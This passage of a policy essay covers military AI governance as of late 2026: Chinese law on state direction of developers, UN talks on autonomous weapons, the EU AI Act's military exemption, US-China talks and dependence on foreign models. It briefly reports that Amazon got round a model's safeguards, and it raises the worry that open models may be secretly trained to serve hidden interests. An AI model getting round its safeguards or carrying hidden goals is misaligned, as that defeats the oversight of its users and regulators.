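The argument about verification has also become less convincing. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, though they accepted that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. But a commercial developer can train an office assistant and an attempt at superintelligence in the same data centre, and the first may turn into the second. Satellite images could show inspectors the building but not what the company was training in it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), note a marked increase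 in projects that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

Others reject the idea of a decisive advantage. Amadori and colleagues call this view the replacement doctrine. On this view, AI will take over much human work without letting one country overpower all the others. If that is right, *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't apply, but the race objection is also much less worrying. A country that limited its use of AI might then lose some efficiency, but probably not its independence.

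Katzke and Futerman offer little guidance on the military uses of today's models. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors would struggle to tell military uses from civilian ones and would learn too many other secrets while trying. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones and cyberweapons.

### How the party directs China's developers

People who make the race objection often add that Chinese developers can't refuse their government. Chinese law largely supports this claim. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Company Law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. The National Defence Law puts the armed forces under the party's leadership, and Xi Jinping chairs the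 Central Military Commission, which commands them. Since 2017 he has also headed a party commission for military-civil fusion, the policy of moving technology between the civilian sector and the armed forces.

In practice, the Chinese military mostly buys what it wants, and it has so many willing sellers that it rarely needs to force anyone. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the military published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the suppliers that had won at least two of them reported no state ownership.

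Chinese companies sometimes announce their own limits. In 2022, the robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and others in pledging not to arm its general-purpose robots. Two years later, Chinese soldiers used a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's in a military exercise. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. American companies' limits have not prevented Chinese military use either. In 2024, researchers from institutes including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, an open model from Meta. Meta's terms at the time forbade military use.

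China regulates its AI developers quite strictly, but mainly to protect the Communist Party. Its 2023 interim rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and require a security assessment for services able to influence public opinion. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model built solely for the army or the police. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does bind government agencies, and it allows cameras that identify people in public places only where public security requires them. That purpose covers most of what a police force would want to use them for, and the courts that interpret the law answer to the party.

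In a paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022, China proposed banning autonomous weapons only if they have all of five characteristics. One is that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban.

Xi has an unusually strong reason to want forces that can't plot against him. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals who served as his deputies on the military commission.

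### International rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act is the only measure in the table that binds anyone, and it exempts armies and intelligence services.

| Measure | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules yet | The 128 parties to the convention, if they agree | No inspections so far; wreckage, witnesses and leaks |
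| Summit declarations on military AI | No | States that endorse them | Only if a state reports itself or somebody leaks |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers, sellers and users in the EU, except for purely military or security uses | Regulators can examine civilian systems |
| US-China AI dialogue | No | The two governments | It sets no limit that either could breach |

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times explains in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they met to decide whether to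 negotiate a treaty.

Around 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Magnus Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions.

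The campaigners call this a defeat, but the new mandate still allows for a binding protocol. A group of experts has two years to develop the instrument and may recommend that it become one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Any member could veto that recommendation. Until a protocol is adopted, the ordinary law of war applies, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

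No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions aren't binding. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted one on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, but it would not bind the states that stayed out, which would probably include those with the best autonomous weapons.

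Even an undemanding limit can meet opposition at the UN. In 2025, states there voted 118 to 9 for a draft resolution demanding human control over nuclear weapons that use AI in their command systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted no. The three Western powers had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in 2024, so the no votes are poor evidence that these states want machines to launch missiles. They apparently prefer to make the promise themselves rather than have the General Assembly demand it.

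The military AI summits have lost the support of the United States and China. Both endorsed a call for responsible use at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. More than 50 countries have endorsed an American-led declaration of 2023 on military AI, but China and Russia have not. None of these documents provides for inspections.

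The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company does the work. The Act therefore still covers a general-purpose model as a civilian product while exempting an army's use of it, and it applies again if the army lends its system to the police for law enforcement. The Act allows police to use live face recognition in public places only in a few listed cases. An intelligence service doing the same for national security would be outside the Act, so no regulator could use it to inspect the system. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. The EU's highest court also ruled in 2020, in a case about phone and internet records, that a government can't exempt itself from EU law just by invoking national security.

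The US-China dialogue is even more modest. In September Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to discuss how to test models before release and keep humans in control, but he did not say whether the channel was working. When Trump and Xi next met, on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

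The channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing it had not ordered an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the channel. A Brookings Institution researcher tells the same paper that an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The dialogue might eventually help build the trust needed to resolve a trust dilemma, but it currently includes no verification.

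### States that depend on foreign models

Most countries don't train their own frontier models, so a foreign company and the government that regulates it set the limits on the models they use.

In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to bar anyone outside the United States, and any foreigner inside it, from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable model, after Amazon found a way round some of its safeguards. Anthropic treated the order as requiring it to shut the model down. *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* (2026), a column in the Oman Observer, took the order as a warning that Washington would control the "on-off switch" for every economy that relied on American AI. The order was probably meant more to keep a flawed model from China than to coerce allies, but whatever the motive, a hospital or ministry that depended on the model would have lost access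 to it.

In March 2025, while the United States was pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, it briefly cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. An army that relied on a foreign AI model to plan its defence would be at least as exposed.

A supplier can also use this power against abuse. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit had used them to store a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, but by then the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere. People in a country with weak courts might welcome a foreign company's refusal to help their government watch them, but they can't vote for the company's directors.

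A state that depends on foreign AI can buy from suppliers in several countries or demand a notice period in its contracts, although neither protects it fully against an export ban. It can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, which no foreign company can switch off, but it has no right to the next model and will probably still need imported chips. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so a government that adopts one to escape American control has to consider whether the developer secretly trained it to serve someone else's interests. France has chosen the more expensive option of a domestic supplier, and its armed forces signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral. This protects France from a foreign cut-off, but French citizens depend on their own institutions to limit what the state does with the model.
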